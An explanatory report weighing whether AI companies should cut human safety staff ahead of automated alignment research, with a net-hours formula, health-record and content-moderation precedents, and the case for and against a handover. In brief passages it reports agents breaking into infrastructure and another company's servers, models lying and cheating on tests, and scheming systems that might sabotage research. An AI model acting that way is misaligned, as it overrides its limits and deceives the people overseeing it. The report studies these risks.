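# Cutting human safety staff on the strength of expected AI research automation

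## Background: safety staff, automated research and health records

Some AI companies expect their own systems to do most alignment research within a few years, and must decide how many safety staff to employ until then. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Safety staff are the employees who do this research, test models for danger, monitor their use or decide whether the company may release a model. Keeping all of them may mean spending money on work that software could soon do for less, but cutting staff too soon may leave the company with software that cannot do the work without them.

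OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028 and notes that such a system could also work on safety and alignment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in August 2026 that safety research must be automated to keep pace with AI that helps to build itself, and suggested that Claude might one day align its own successors. An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments with little human help. A handover means giving such systems the main responsibility for research or oversight that people did before. Oversight means checking what AI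 systems do and produce, with the power to correct or stop them.

By its own account, OpenAI had not reached that point in September 2026. People there still set research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated research at a very advanced stage of automation. One way to cross it is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Crossing the threshold triggers stricter safeguards. The threshold does not govern staffing, and a company could cut its safety teams long before its models passed such a test.

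### What safety staff do

Safety staff do four different jobs, and an AI system that is good at one of them may be of little use in another.

The first job is research. Staff design training methods, build tests for misbehaviour and study why a model behaves as it does. The tasks in an OpenAI advertisement for a safety researcher include deliberately training models to misbehave so that the team can study them, and preparing for a time when people can no longer monitor a model's written reasoning. The researcher would also track how much of the company's technical work AI has automated, to guide near-term spending on alignment and security. Safety researchers therefore produce some of the evidence a company would use to decide how many of them to employ. AI systems already do a good deal of this research. In January 2026, Jan Leike of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude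 was writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the reading of transcripts, which record what a model did in a test.

Testing a model before release requires human judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes automated evaluations that indicate whether a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability, such as being able to help a novice create a known biological threat. Staff then weigh other evidence, such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model) and tests by outside organisations. Some automated evaluations can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has, so someone has to interpret the results.

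Once people start using a model, OpenAI monitors it through automated detection, human review and investigations. Employees, users, regulators and the press also report problems. Staff sort these reports, look for the cause and contain the damage. The workload depends on how many people use the models and how often something goes wrong, so it can grow even in a year when the research team has little to do.

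The last job is to hold a release back. Few people have this authority, and its extent differs between companies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision, and OpenAI (2025) described a board committee with the authority to delay a release over safety concerns. At Anthropic, a designated employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, and shares final authority over the company's risk reports with the chief executive. Approving a release takes far fewer hours than testing it, so a company could automate nearly all the hours of safety work and leave this authority with the same people. But an officer who wants to delay a profitable release needs evidence strong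 enough to justify the delay, and that evidence comes from the people who do the other three jobs.

### Anticipatory cuts

An anticipatory cut is a reduction in staff that a company justifies by a gain it expects but has not yet measured. It can take the form of a layoff, a hiring freeze, an unfilled post or the reassignment of people to other work. Any of these is anticipatory if it happens before the company has evidence of the gain, whether or not that evidence comes later.

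OpenAI's account includes a small example of a cut made after a measured gain rather than in expectation of one. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took their problems to coding agents (AI systems that write and run code by themselves), and one team stopped its sessions and worked on improving its systems instead. OpenAI also looked at one of its main internal support channels, where posts had declined, and found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. Checking whether the questions had moved matters as much as measuring the decline, because demand for help may fall in one place only because people are seeking it in another.

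In a footnote, Leike reports an informal poll from around November 2025 in which alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. The poll is weaker evidence than its figures may suggest, because it shows only that these managers preferred a smaller team with the tools to a full team without them. Before cutting staff, a company needs to know whether a smaller team with the tools could do as much as a full team with the tools, and nobody asked the managers that.

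From outside, other changes in a safety team can look like an anticipatory cut. A reorganisation changes who reports to whom, and it is a cut only if fewer hours go to safety work afterwards. For example, OpenAI merged safety and research under one executive in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The *Financial Times* also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which the company disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A resignation is the employee's choice. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*), so his departure does not show how many people Anthropic wanted to employ.

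When someone leaves and a company keeps the post vacant because it expects AI to do the work, it has made an anticipatory cut, even though it has dismissed nobody. If a team of 20 loses three people a year and replaces none of them, it has 11 people after three years, and the lost working hours are the same as if the company had laid off nine. Unlike a layoff, this happens without an announcement and probably without a single meeting at which anyone decides that 11 people are enough. A post that a company planned but never advertised because it expected AI to do the work is also an anticipatory cut, though outsiders can hardly ever observe one.

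Fortune (2026), writing about business in general, distinguished layoffs made "in premature anticipation" of AI gains from layoffs that companies make for other reasons but attribute to AI. The research firm Forrester calls both practices "AI-washing". Only the first kind is anticipatory in the sense used here, but a press release may read the same for both.

### Net hours freed

Whether a cut is affordable depends on how many hours of human work the new system really releases. A simple formula keeps the parts separate:

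**F = T − C − W**

F is the net hours freed. T is the hours of old work the system takes over. C is the hours people spend checking, supervising and repairing what the system does. W is the hours of new work the system creates.

In a hypothetical office of 120 employees, an assistant spends 30 hours a week typing up expense claims. The office buys software that does all of the typing, so T is 30. An accountant now spends 4 hours a week correcting claims the software misread, so C is 4. Each employee also spends 15 minutes a week photographing receipts and choosing expense codes, so W is 30 hours across the office. The office loses 4 hours a week (30 − 4 − 30 = −4). If this took each employee five minutes, W would be 10 hours and the office would gain 16 hours a week.

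The budget would look the same in both cases. It would show the assistant's salary saved, minus the price of the software, because the employees are paid the same whether or not they spend a quarter of an hour on receipts. The 120 employees do not record this new work, so a manager who reads only the accounts will see a gain even when total work has risen. Something similar could happen in an AI company that stopped hiring people to review doubtful model behaviour and left senior researchers to handle the cases between their other tasks.

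In AI research, the figures that are easiest to collect do not correspond exactly to the terms in the formula. OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation in mid-August 2026. This measures how long the agents ran rather than T, since agents may spend hours on something a person would have done quickly or would never have tried. The same account gives some indication of C: over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI did not report how long the interventions took. An example of W comes from July 2026, when OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system for a time, and teams had to rebuild their workflows under tighter restrictions.

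As use grows, C and W can rise without limit, but T cannot exceed the hours people used to spend on the old work. Suppose a team used to spend 100 hours a week running 40 experiments, and agents take over all of it. If a person needs half an hour to check each result, checking takes 20 hours and the team saves 80. If the agents then run 200 experiments a week, checking takes 100 hours and the team saves no time, though it has five times as many results. The extra results may be well worth having, but they do not make any staff dispensable. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, perhaps partly because the company had more computing power.

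AI systems can also take over some of the checking, which would reduce the half hour. One of the main disagreements between supporters and critics of a handover is how far people can rely on one AI system to check another.

### The health-record case

American medicine went through a change of this kind on a national scale. Clinicians used to keep a patient's history in a paper chart, a folder of notes, orders and test results. Many doctors dictated their longer notes, and a transcriptionist typed up the recordings for the chart.

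An electronic health record (EHR) is the software that clinicians use in place of paper folders to write notes, order drugs and tests, and read patient data. Some clinicians work with a scribe, who enters notes into the EHR during the visit. A transcriptionist also saves the clinician typing, but works from a finished dictation. An AI scribe is software that drafts the note from a recording of the conversation between clinician and patient.

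The federal government paid for much of the change. In 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act as part of an economic stimulus law. It set up incentive programmes under Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. HHS OIG, the federal health department's inspector general, explains that the government paid hospitals and clinicians who attested to "meaningful use" of certified EHR software, and that clinicians reported their own data through a government website. A physician could receive up to $44,000 under Medicare, according to CIO's *Feds have given $7.7B in EHR money to doctors, hospitals*, and providers who missed the deadlines faced penalties.

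Medicaid incentive payments came to $8.93 billion between January 2011 and December 2014, according to official figures from CMS, the federal agency responsible for both insurance programmes. About $5.7 billion of that went to providers for adopting, installing or upgrading a system, and the remaining $3.2 billion was for meaningful use. Neither kind of payment depended on proof that the software had saved anybody time. Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS has paid $28B in MU incentives*, also based on CMS data, gives a total of $28.1 billion for the two programmes by the end of 2014.

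*Health Information Technology*, a 2005 RAND study by Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, projected efficiency savings of $77 billion a year or more, but also warned that those who pay for such systems generally do not receive the savings. This is the expense-claim problem at the scale of a national health system, since different people can pay for the system, receive the savings and do the work.

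The health records case is useful for the decision about safety staff because the work is similar in some respects. Clinicians, like alignment researchers, are scarce and expensive, and they make judgements that others cannot easily make for them. They work with people who do more routine tasks, such as typing, and whose salaries are an obvious place to look for savings. Health systems bought the software before anyone could know how it would affect the working day. Enough years have now passed for researchers to study what happened to each term of the formula.

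Researchers have struggled to measure documentation burden, the time and effort that clinicians spend entering and reading records beyond what care itself needs. *Measurement of clinical documentation burden among physicians and nurses* (Moy, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the literature up to April 2020, more than a decade after the HITECH Act, and found 35 studies that measured it, with no agreed method among them. The 15 studies that looked at shifts used nine different definitions of when a shift began and ended. Some studies stopped the clock after 30 seconds without activity and others waited as long as 10 minutes, so the same work could produce quite different totals.

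The EHR of 2009 mostly stored and moved what people entered, and clinicians still had to supply the content of their notes. An automated alignment researcher also does part of the thinking, and its abilities change from one model to the next. T could therefore be far larger in alignment research than it ever could in record-keeping. This makes the health-record case better evidence about C and W than about T, and C and W are the terms a forecast of savings is most likely to leave out.

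## What AI companies have done with their safety staff

OpenAI has closed or reorganised safety teams several times since 2024, but it does not appear to have said it did so because AI would take over their work. Meta and TikTok have given automation as a reason for cutting staff, but the people they cut reviewed new products or moderated posts and did not research alignment.

### Closures, departures and dismissals at OpenAI

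In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It closed the team in May 2024, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike, who now works at Anthropic, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

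Other people left over the following months. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April. By his count, about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work, and about 16 remained in August. He described people leaving as the company turned towards products, and did not describe layoffs: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." His numbers are rough, since he was a critic who no longer worked there. OpenAI defended its safety record in the reply Goldman quotes, but gave no count of its own.

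OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left to do independent policy research. CNBC reported that its members would move to other teams and that OpenAI supported Brundage's decision. A month before, OpenAI had created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* that the company had disbanded that team in early 2026 and transferred all seven employees. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, the company called this a routine reorganisation and said the employees would do similar work elsewhere in the company. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and left OpenAI that summer.

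OpenAI's stated reason for its July 2026 reorganisation is hard to reconcile with a plan to need fewer people. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that "the demands on safety continue to increase". OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen therefore put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Stan points out that OpenAI had now placed its safety organisation under a research executive twice in less than two years.

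A few weeks later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. The newspaper said OpenAI had given biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams and called the change part of a "streamlining process" before its planned stock market listing. OpenAI disputed the report, saying that the team still existed and that its research leaders reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget corrected its own story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) because it now understood that only the head of the team had changed. The former head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on AI that improves itself.

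The dispute has limited bearing on staffing. Even on the *Financial Times* account, "nobody appears to have lost a job", as TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) put it. Somebody at OpenAI also still had the authority to hold a model back, since the company slowed its next model in early August after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached a critical threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the team's members now spend fewer hours on safety work.

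OpenAI lost several senior safety people that summer. Besides Heidecke and Achiam, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had joined less than a year earlier, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Other executives left around the same time, and an unnamed source described the departures to Axios as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders.

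In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's statement that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The researchers disagreed. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI denied this in a statement that ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also carries. The dispute was about conduct and loyalty, and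 neither side suggested that software had made the researchers redundant.

### Meta's risk reviewers

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and also develops AI models, is a closer precedent. Its risk reviewers used to check new features for threats to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of misleading or toxic content. A feature could not reach users until they approved it, so their role resembled that of safety staff who can hold back a model.

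NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (May 2025) reported from internal documents that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements that the team must verify it has met before launch. People still review some projects, such as those involving new risks, but the product team decides whether to request a human review. Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, but the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including youth risk and AI safety. EMARKETER cites a report by The Information that privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches.

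Meta cut risk-review staff in October 2025. Michel Protti, its chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told employees in a memo that Meta had moved from bespoke manual reviews to "a more consistent and automated process". As a result, he wrote, "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* reports more than 100 job cuts. Protti gave no figure, but a spokesperson confirmed the cuts and the memo, according to Briefly's *Meta told some employees their jobs are being replaced by tech*. For scale, Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* reports that over 3,000 people focus primarily on privacy.

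AI's role in this is less clear than the headlines suggested. In the quoted parts of the memo, Protti wrote about standard processes and technology, and Radical Compliance says Meta may simply have been correcting for years of hurried hiring. Replacing individual reviews with a standard form can save reviewers a lot of time, with or without a language model.

By Protti's account, the gain came before the cut, so the cut was not anticipatory. Outsiders have only his word for the gain. The system had been rolling out since about April, which left roughly six months before the cut to find out whether it missed anything important, and some missed risks would take longer to surface. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, Protti (2026) later wrote that AI does a first pass in most cases, experts double-check it, and human judgement remains. He described better results but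 gave no error rates or figure for hours saved.

Some of the reviewers' work also moved to the product teams, who now answer the questionnaire and check the requirements. This new work is the W in the formula for net hours freed. AI can reduce it by filling in documents in advance, which Protti says it does. But product teams can also reduce it by checking carelessly, and Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, who was Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Under the formula, a careless check would count as time saved, so quality has to be measured along with hours.

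### Content moderators at TikTok and Meta

TikTok has cited automation more often. When it announced cuts to its British moderation and safety teams in October 2024, it said automated technologies now removed 80% of the content that broke its rules (TBIJ, 2024). Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in World* (2024) gives AI moderation as the most prominent reason for cuts in Malaysia that year. In July 2025 TikTok announced plans to cut about 165 jobs in Berlin, 150 of them in trust and safety (Eurofound, 2025). Cuts affecting hundreds of British moderators followed in August 2025, when TikTok argued that AI identified over 85% of the content it removed, according to Vox Markets.

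These percentages only weakly support cuts on that scale. If automation's share of removals rose from 80% to 85%, the share left to people fell from 20% to 15%, which is a quarter less work if the total number of removals and their difficulty stay the same. The cases left to people probably get harder, because software takes the clear ones first. Neither percentage accounts for harmful videos that nobody found or harmless ones that the software took down.

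TikTok planned to replace its whole Berlin moderation team with AI and contract workers, according to The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025). Some of the work from the 150 jobs lost there therefore went to other people rather than to software. In Britain, TikTok combined automation with a plan to concentrate moderation in fewer places, according to Neowin's *TikTok letting go of hundreds of UK moderators for AI systems*. The union suggested another motive for the British cuts, which came a week before staff were due to vote on union recognition. TikTok said the number of disturbing videos its staff viewed had fallen by 60% since it introduced the AI systems.

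In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderation companies over the next few years, RTÉ reported. It said it would deploy its more advanced AI systems only after seeing them "consistently perform better than our current methods", according to Social Media Today. If Meta keeps to this condition, its cuts will follow demonstrated AI performance rather than expected performance. By June, AI had replaced half of the human reviews, according to press coverage collected in the OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026).

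A company can test a moderation system fairly directly by giving it posts that experienced moderators have already judged and comparing its answers with theirs. Some safety staff work, such as sorting reports of misuse, can be tested the same way. Much alignment research cannot, because nobody yet has the right answers to compare with.

### What the cases have in common

| Date | Unit | People affected | Reason the company gave | Automation cited? |
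|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Both leaders left; work moved to other teams | Closer integration with research | No |
| 2024 | OpenAI, AGI safety staff | About 14 of 30 left, by Kokotajlo's count | None; mostly resignations | No |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Leader left; members moved to other teams | Support for leader's choice to work independently | No |
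| 2024 | TikTok, moderators in Britain and Malaysia | No figure in the sources above | Stronger global moderation; more automated removal | Yes |
| July 2025 | TikTok, Berlin | About 165, of whom 150 in trust and safety | Work to go to AI and contractors | Yes |
| August 2025 | TikTok, British moderators | Hundreds | Fewer locations; better AI | Yes |
| October 2025 | Meta, risk review | More than 100 | Standard, automated process needs fewer roles | Yes, though the quoted memo does not name AI |
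| Early 2026 | OpenAI, mission alignment | Seven moved to other teams | Routine reorganisation | No |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, all safety teams | New reporting line; head of safety systems left | Faster releases and harder coordination | No |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | No known job losses; head changed role | "Streamlining", per the *Financial Times*; OpenAI denies closing the team | No |
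| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI, safety researchers | Three dismissed | Breach of policies on sensitive information | No |

No frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable AI models) appears to have said publicly that it cut alignment researchers because AI would do their work. OpenAI's critics have reasons to worry about how much influence its safety staff have, but resignations and transfers are poor evidence that the company is replacing those staff with software. The automation cases come from jobs in which people apply written rules to many similar items, and there are too few of them to show how an AI company would treat its researchers.

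### Headcounts and unfilled posts

Labs may still have cut safety staffing in anticipation of AI automation without announcing it, by leaving posts unfilled. Unlike a layoff, this involves no memo that could leak and no dismissals that a union could oppose. To detect such a cut, an outsider would need two headcounts taken at different times by the same method, and the number of posts the company had originally planned.

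The available figures fall far short of this. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's court case against the company that about 200 people there worked on safety. He included people who build guardrails, run evaluations, write the rules for model behaviour and conduct investigations (The Verge, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). Kokotajlo had counted only those concerned with AGI, so the two numbers do not show that OpenAI's safety staff grew from 16 to 200, or that the 14 people who left in 2024 were not replaced.

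Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not appear to publish comparable counts. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. She called the estimate rough. Kolter's 200 people would fill much of the plane, so either the other teams are small or she used a narrower definition.

Job advertisements show that OpenAI still wants safety researchers, but not whether it is hiring them. In 2026 it advertised for people to train and test agents for safety, and did not require previous safety experience. In August 2026, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), based on an archive of job boards, listed a post in robustness and safety training that had been open for 3.2 years and one in alignment that had been open for two. These may be standing advertisements through which OpenAI has hired many people,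 or it may have struggled to find anyone suitable. It could also stop hiring and leave both online.

Safety staffing could fall relative to the work even if headcount stayed the same. Chen's memo describes shorter intervals between releases. If OpenAI kept 200 safety staff and released models twice as often, each release would get half as much of their time. AI tools might make up the difference, but if managers assumed that they would, the effect would be the same as an anticipatory cut.

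Outside assessors also make safety staff harder to count. In November 2026 OpenAI began placing staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire inside the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These people add to the human checking but are not counted as OpenAI employees. If OpenAI later employed fewer testers of its own, an outsider would have to find out whether AI or people from other organisations had taken over their work.

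## The case for handing alignment research to AI systems

People who argue for automating alignment research fear that human researchers will be too slow. They rarely argue for it to save money. They say AI systems should do most of the research, which is easily mistaken for the claim that a company will then need fewer people, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### Why human researchers may be too slow

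The argument starts from capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more powerful. AI already speeds up this work, and each better system can help build the next. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, writes that he most fears a future in which this loop accelerates while safety still depends on "slow, scarce humans". Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives an estimate of only about 100 full-time researchers on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 by 2025. That is quick growth for a research field, but a company can get six times as many AI agents just by buying more computing power.

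If people cannot keep up, either capabilities research has to slow down or alignment research has to speed up. Carlsmith would welcome a slowdown but doubts that the world will manage a long one. He also thinks it unwise to count on alignment being easy or on powerful AI taking decades to arrive, which leaves automating alignment research. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, is much less optimistic about automation but reaches a similar conclusion. He told Transformer that if progress speeds up, "you don't have better options".

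The last step of the argument supposes that people, working without AI, could eventually build a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) that does what they intend. Such a system would also be an excellent alignment researcher, so building an AI researcher of merely human level cannot be harder. People who could build the superintelligence could therefore build the human-level researcher first and use its help. Carlsmith calls this human-level system an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". He adds that it might succeed even if people alone would have failed, for example if it is somewhat better at research than they are.

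The argument holds only for a system that does the work as well as it appears to. Jan Leike's version requires that the model be as good as people at alignment research and that people have reason to trust it more than themselves. The second condition is probably harder to meet. People usually have good evidence that a human colleague was trying to get a result right. Carlsmith points out that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, so its results need closer checking than the same results from a person.

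### From Superalignment to Leike's 2026 essay

OpenAI adopted the idea as a company plan in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the Superalignment team led by Leike and Sutskever. The team aimed to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years by building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and running it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The team planned to test the automated researcher by searching it for bad behaviour and by training misaligned models on purpose to see whether the team's methods caught them.

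Leike explained the plan in a podcast interview, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He expected AI to take over the team's work one type of task at a time, rather than one employee at a time. He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks to get a really large gain. He also argued that even if automation helped capabilities research just as much, the help would make a bigger difference in alignment because it is the smaller field.

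The effect of AI automation on the balance between alignment and capabilities research depends on how many AI researchers each gets. If there were 600 human alignment researchers and 6,000 human capabilities researchers, adding 10,000 AI researchers to each group would take alignment from a tenth of the size of capabilities research to about two thirds. Adding AI researchers in proportion to each group's present size would keep alignment at a tenth. A company chooses between these outcomes when it divides up its compute.

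OpenAI closed the team after less than a year, and Leike took the idea to Anthropic. In January 2026, *Alignment is not solved* described the progress there. Claude wrote code and read transcripts, and it could run standard jobs, such as evaluations and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), mostly by itself. It also audited other models by putting them in difficult situations and checking whether they misbehaved. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude models had been passing the alignment team's interview on research brainstorming.

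Leike thinks the automated researcher is "in sight" because the remaining work looks to him like a series of small improvements, which gives Anthropic time to adjust its safeguards along the way. Current models had also proved easier to align than he feared. Early in 2025, models that lied and cheated on tests worried him enough that he wrote an internal memo. Later that year, fairly simple additions to the training data brought one kind of misbehaviour close to zero in Anthropic's tests. In several areas of alignment research, researchers can now measure progress with a number, so an AI system can work on them without a person judging every step.

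Research also takes taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and Leike concedes that models may continue to lack it. In that case, he would let them try many ideas, filter the findings and repeat the interesting experiments. He adds that decisions of taste take up very little of his team's time. But a task that takes 2% of the time today could take nearly all of it once machines do the rest. A reader commenting on the essay argues that taste is not a separate task. Someone who writes research code decides dozens of times what to plot and which odd pattern to mention, and a company cannot double-check every choice.

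Leike is frank about the largest gap, which is how to supervise hard tasks that have no clear right answer. Alignment research is one of these tasks. His team spent a good part of 2025 on the problem, made little progress, and does not really know why. The team can still read and understand what its models produce, which he calls doing alignment "on easy mode".

### How a handover could fail

Carlsmith wants companies to try "extremely hard" to automate alignment research, though most of his essay is about how the attempt could fail.

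Most of Carlsmith's essay concerns how to evaluate research. Some research aims to improve a number, so its results are easy to check. Some is like ordinary science, where people argue about what an experiment means but can run another one. A third kind, which Carlsmith calls conceptual, can be checked only by more thinking. Examples are working out how an AI system might come to deceive its developers, or judging whether a whole safety strategy makes sense. People have a poor record of settling such questions, in philosophy and politics as much as in AI. Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. He is only cautiously optimistic that the first stage can succeed without major conceptual advances.

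Scheming, in which an AI system deliberately works against its developers and hides it, would make all of this harder. A scheming system might sabotage research or hold back good ideas. Carlsmith thinks the first systems able to do this research may well not scheme. If they did, he would look for another plan first, and would use them only temporarily, on work that people can check very thoroughly.

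The remaining failures are mundane. A company may have a capable automated researcher and still give it too little time, compute or money. Carlsmith, one of the most careful advocates of automation, also includes a shortage of staff among these failures, and he writes in a footnote that they worry him more directly than the others.

### AI researchers as new hires

Critics often say that every AI company plans to have AI do its "alignment homework". Carlsmith replies that nobody objects to AI doing our cancer homework. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, rejects the description, at least for his own company. He sees AI-driven alignment research much like hiring. There is a lot of work, more workers can get more of it done, and he wants the most competent ones he can find, including ones more competent than he is. Hiring people does not make hiring a manager's plan. Google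 DeepMind's published approach to misalignment relies on methods such as better oversight, robust training, monitoring and limits on what a model can access, and Shah thinks these could help a great deal. Faster safety research through AI is mostly a background assumption in that approach.

Someone who thinks those methods will fail against superintelligence can answer that the company will have to fall back on AI labour, whatever it calls its plan. Shah replies that this is the critic's belief, not Google DeepMind's. He also accepts that an AI's work, like a new recruit's, may look good only because the manager is bad at judging it, and he considers this risk more severe with AI.

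Taken literally, the comparison does not imply a smaller staff. Managers usually hire because they have more work than their current staff can do, and new recruits need supervision.

### What supporters say about human numbers

None of these authors appears to have said how many people a company should employ after a handover. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would still have a human Superalignment team, Leike said he would be "excited to be replaced by AI". He added that, judging from experience, people would end up doing whatever the AI could not, and that some should always stay in the loop. These might not be the same people, since the work could require quite different skills. OpenAI was recruiting at the time, and its announcement of the automated researcher also advertised jobs.

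Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer contribute anything meaningful to the safety or quality of the research. This is much stricter than a handover, in which people can keep checking the work. He stresses that AI systems could do alignment research at the level of the best human experts long before a hand-off, perhaps with people watching the results and stepping in only when they see a problem. He leaves open how large a role people should have at that stage.

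In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic write that they have far more promising research directions than researchers, and that every hour someone spends on a well-defined problem is lost to vaguer, riskier ideas that need human judgement. They want to hand the well-defined problems to AI systems so that the same people can work on the vaguer ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, describes human oversight as "essential" and calls for people to inspect both the results and the methods.

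In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner started some of their AI agents from ideas written by experienced safety researchers. These agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so a company may not need people to propose starting points for problems with good benchmarks. Chen and colleagues still have people choose or build the benchmarks beforehand and refine the best methods afterwards.

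### The economic case for a smaller staff

A finance director could make a better case for cuts than any of these authors does, using mostly their figures. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an automated researcher at roughly $4 an hour, counting only the use of the AI model, against the $150 an hour they pay human researchers. Wen and colleagues include the computing power for experiments and put the cost at about $22. Even at $22, a company gets almost seven hours of AI research for the price of one hour of a person's time, and it can stop paying when it runs out of work.

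Hourly cost can be a poor guide to the cost of a whole project, though, because an hour of AI research is not worth an hour of human research. Before Wen and colleagues ran their agents, two of the researchers had spent seven days on the same problem. At eight hours a day and $150 an hour, their work would have cost $16,800. The agents ran for 800 hours and cost about $18,000. They were worth the money because they got a far better result, but they cost about as much as the researchers.

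Large teams also lose time to coordination. A team of 20 has 190 pairs of people who may need to keep each other informed, while a team of 10 has only 45. A few researchers with many agents could spend less of the week in meetings, and one of them might even understand the whole project. Agents also have a coordination problem, but it may be easier to fix. Wen and colleagues found that their agents soon converged on the same few ideas, but that giving each one a different and rather vague starting point was enough to make their ideas more varied. This argument is strongest for a single research project. In release testing, a company may want a second person because that person hasn't attended all the same meetings as the first.

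The finance director's best point is probably that the money could buy more research if it were spent on AI. Hiring more people "doesn't scale that well", as Leike told Filan, whereas more chips mean more AI researchers. Suppose a team of ten each work 2,000 hours a year at $150 an hour. Cutting seven of them loses 14,000 hours of human work and saves $2.1 million, which buys about 95,000 hours of AI research at $22 an hour. If the results need an hour of human checking for every 20 hours the agents run, checking takes about 4,800 hours a year. The three remaining people have 6,000, so the exchange looks excellent. But if the results need an hour of checking for every 10 hours, the three would need about 9,500 hours, and much of the research would go unread.

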